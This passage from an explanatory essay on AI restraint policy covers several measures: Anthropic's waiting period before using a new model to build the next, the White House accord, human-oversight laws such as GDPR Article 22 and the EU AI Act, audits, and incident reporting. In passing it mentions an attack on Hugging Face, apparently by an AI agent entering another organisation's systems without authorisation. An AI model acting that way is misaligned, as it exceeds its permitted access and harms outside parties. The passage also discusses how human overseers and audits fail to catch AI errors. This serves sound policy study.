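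The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's own 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, generously, that AI might need six more generations to reach extreme capability once it is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half.

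Outsiders can't check the delay either, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, and released new models ten days before its shares began trading. The post still argues that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic says it used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

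Rivals did not obviously slow down in return. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker is a partisan site, and Google may have trained those models before Amodei wrote. A better test will be whether any rival adopts its own waiting period in 2027.

### The accord and the talks with China

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. The companies did not agree on dates until 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

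Governments have done less to slow AI development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel can stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

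| Pledge | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will pause if it lacks adequate safeguards | Dropped in February for cases without a significant lead |
| Anthropic and OpenAI will give evaluators employee-like access | Kept in part |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model in capability research | Announced on 30 November, too recent to judge |
| The accord's signatories will hire external auditors | Due by 31 December |
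| They will set minimum internal standards, and aim for a first board review | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| The US and China will share reports of AI incidents | Announced in September |

The developers have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice. The main exception is the six-week delay, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

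### Laws that require a person

Governments can change the incentives for every company at once, and several have done so by requiring human involvement in some decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise, but under the first two a person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

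Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, and override or stop them. The main duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Ordinary refunds are not on the high-risk list, so even once these duties apply, they would not stop the shop with the cracked kettle from dismissing its clerk.

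In 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. An employer could still have a manager click "approve" on the software's recommendation, so the value of the ban depends on how well managers review recommendations before approving them.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. They judge an algorithm's advice poorly, deferring to it when it's bad and overriding it when it's good. The policies can also do harm, because an agency can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that oversight works in practice before they use an algorithm.

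Green's evidence comes from government, and a company that bears its own losses has more reason to check whether its reviewers catch mistakes. But testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of dangerous commands, which suggests that the problem extends well beyond government. Under Green's standard, the California employer would have to show that its managers actually reject bad recommendations.

Human oversight can also mislead us about who is at fault. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the "moral crumple zone" in a 2016 conference paper and a 2019 journal article. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its maker. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much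 of the blame fell on the pilots, who had little practice flying the plane by hand at cruising altitude.

The Uber crash in Arizona partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors had found no basis for charging Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was looking at her phone, so she had some control, but Uber had already removed two safeguards that might have made up for her lapse. Similarly, a clerk who has to approve 500 refunds in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and the shop can still blame her for approving a fraudulent one.

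### Rules that don't depend on attention

An audit examines the whole system instead of each action, so it doesn't require anyone to stay alert through thousands of approvals. But auditors compete too, and a firm that charges less and looks less closely may win a contract over a patient auditor who finds faults. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, calls for rules that would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Auditors would profit from such rules, but the argument follows the same logic as the first payoff table, with auditors in place of developers. A regulator could weaken this pressure by assigning auditors to companies, so that no auditor has to please its client. Planting flaws for auditors to find, as Apollo Research proposes for automated AI research, would also help show whether an audit catches anything.

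Incident reports show where oversight has already failed. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, may not have qualified. If developers also had to report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems and the total hours their agents ran, researchers could compare incident rates, as they already do for robotaxis.

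Limits on types of action are probably the easiest to enforce. An article on Mondaq sorts agents by how hard their work is for a person to follow and how much harm they could do. It argues that when both are high, agents are too fast and opaque for a human in the loop to remain a safeguard, and that they need software to monitor them and report to people. Work that is simple and easily reversed needs little supervision.

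Software can enforce limits on actions at almost no cost, as with the invoice company's daily spending limit. A law that set similar limits for everyone, such as on permanently deleting other people's records, would not put a careful firm at a disadvantage. Bengio's proposed guardrail could extend this to actions that are harder to describe in a simple rule. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei wants the most capable models to undergo testing modelled on aircraft inspections, and wants an agency that can block a dangerous release.

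### The case against restraint

Restraint has drawbacks even when everyone observes it. A law requiring a safety driver in every Waymo would probably have raised the price of rides and slowed the spread of cars that crash much less often than human drivers do. A law requiring programmers to approve each command themselves, without an automated check, would let a larger number of dangerous commands through. Delay also postpones medical discoveries, which is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause. These drawbacks are a reason to write rules about results, such as a maximum rate of uncaught errors, instead of requiring a person in every case.

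The second drawback is that careless rivals gain ground. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He proposes waits of up to 90 days before a new model can help build the next. If every American model waited that long and Chinese developers didn't wait, a six-month lead could disappear after two models and a twelve-month lead after four. Those are worst cases, because developers could still use their older models during the wait. Amodei believes the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, provided that the US restricts exports of advanced chips to China. China regards those restrictions as hostile, so his argument for restraint depends on a policy that makes it harder to build the trust needed for a joint agreement.

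Rules can also protect the companies that already lead. An annual compliance bill of $10 million would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, criticised Amodei's plan, arguing that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop AI development.

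California and New York apply the main duties in their frontier AI laws only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether this spares them the cost of compliance. The exemption also leaves room for the kind of careless rival that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge, because a small developer with a strong model could cut oversight and win customers from larger developers that are not allowed to. A threshold based on what a model can do would close that gap, but a small company with a dangerous model would then have to pay for the same inspections as Google.
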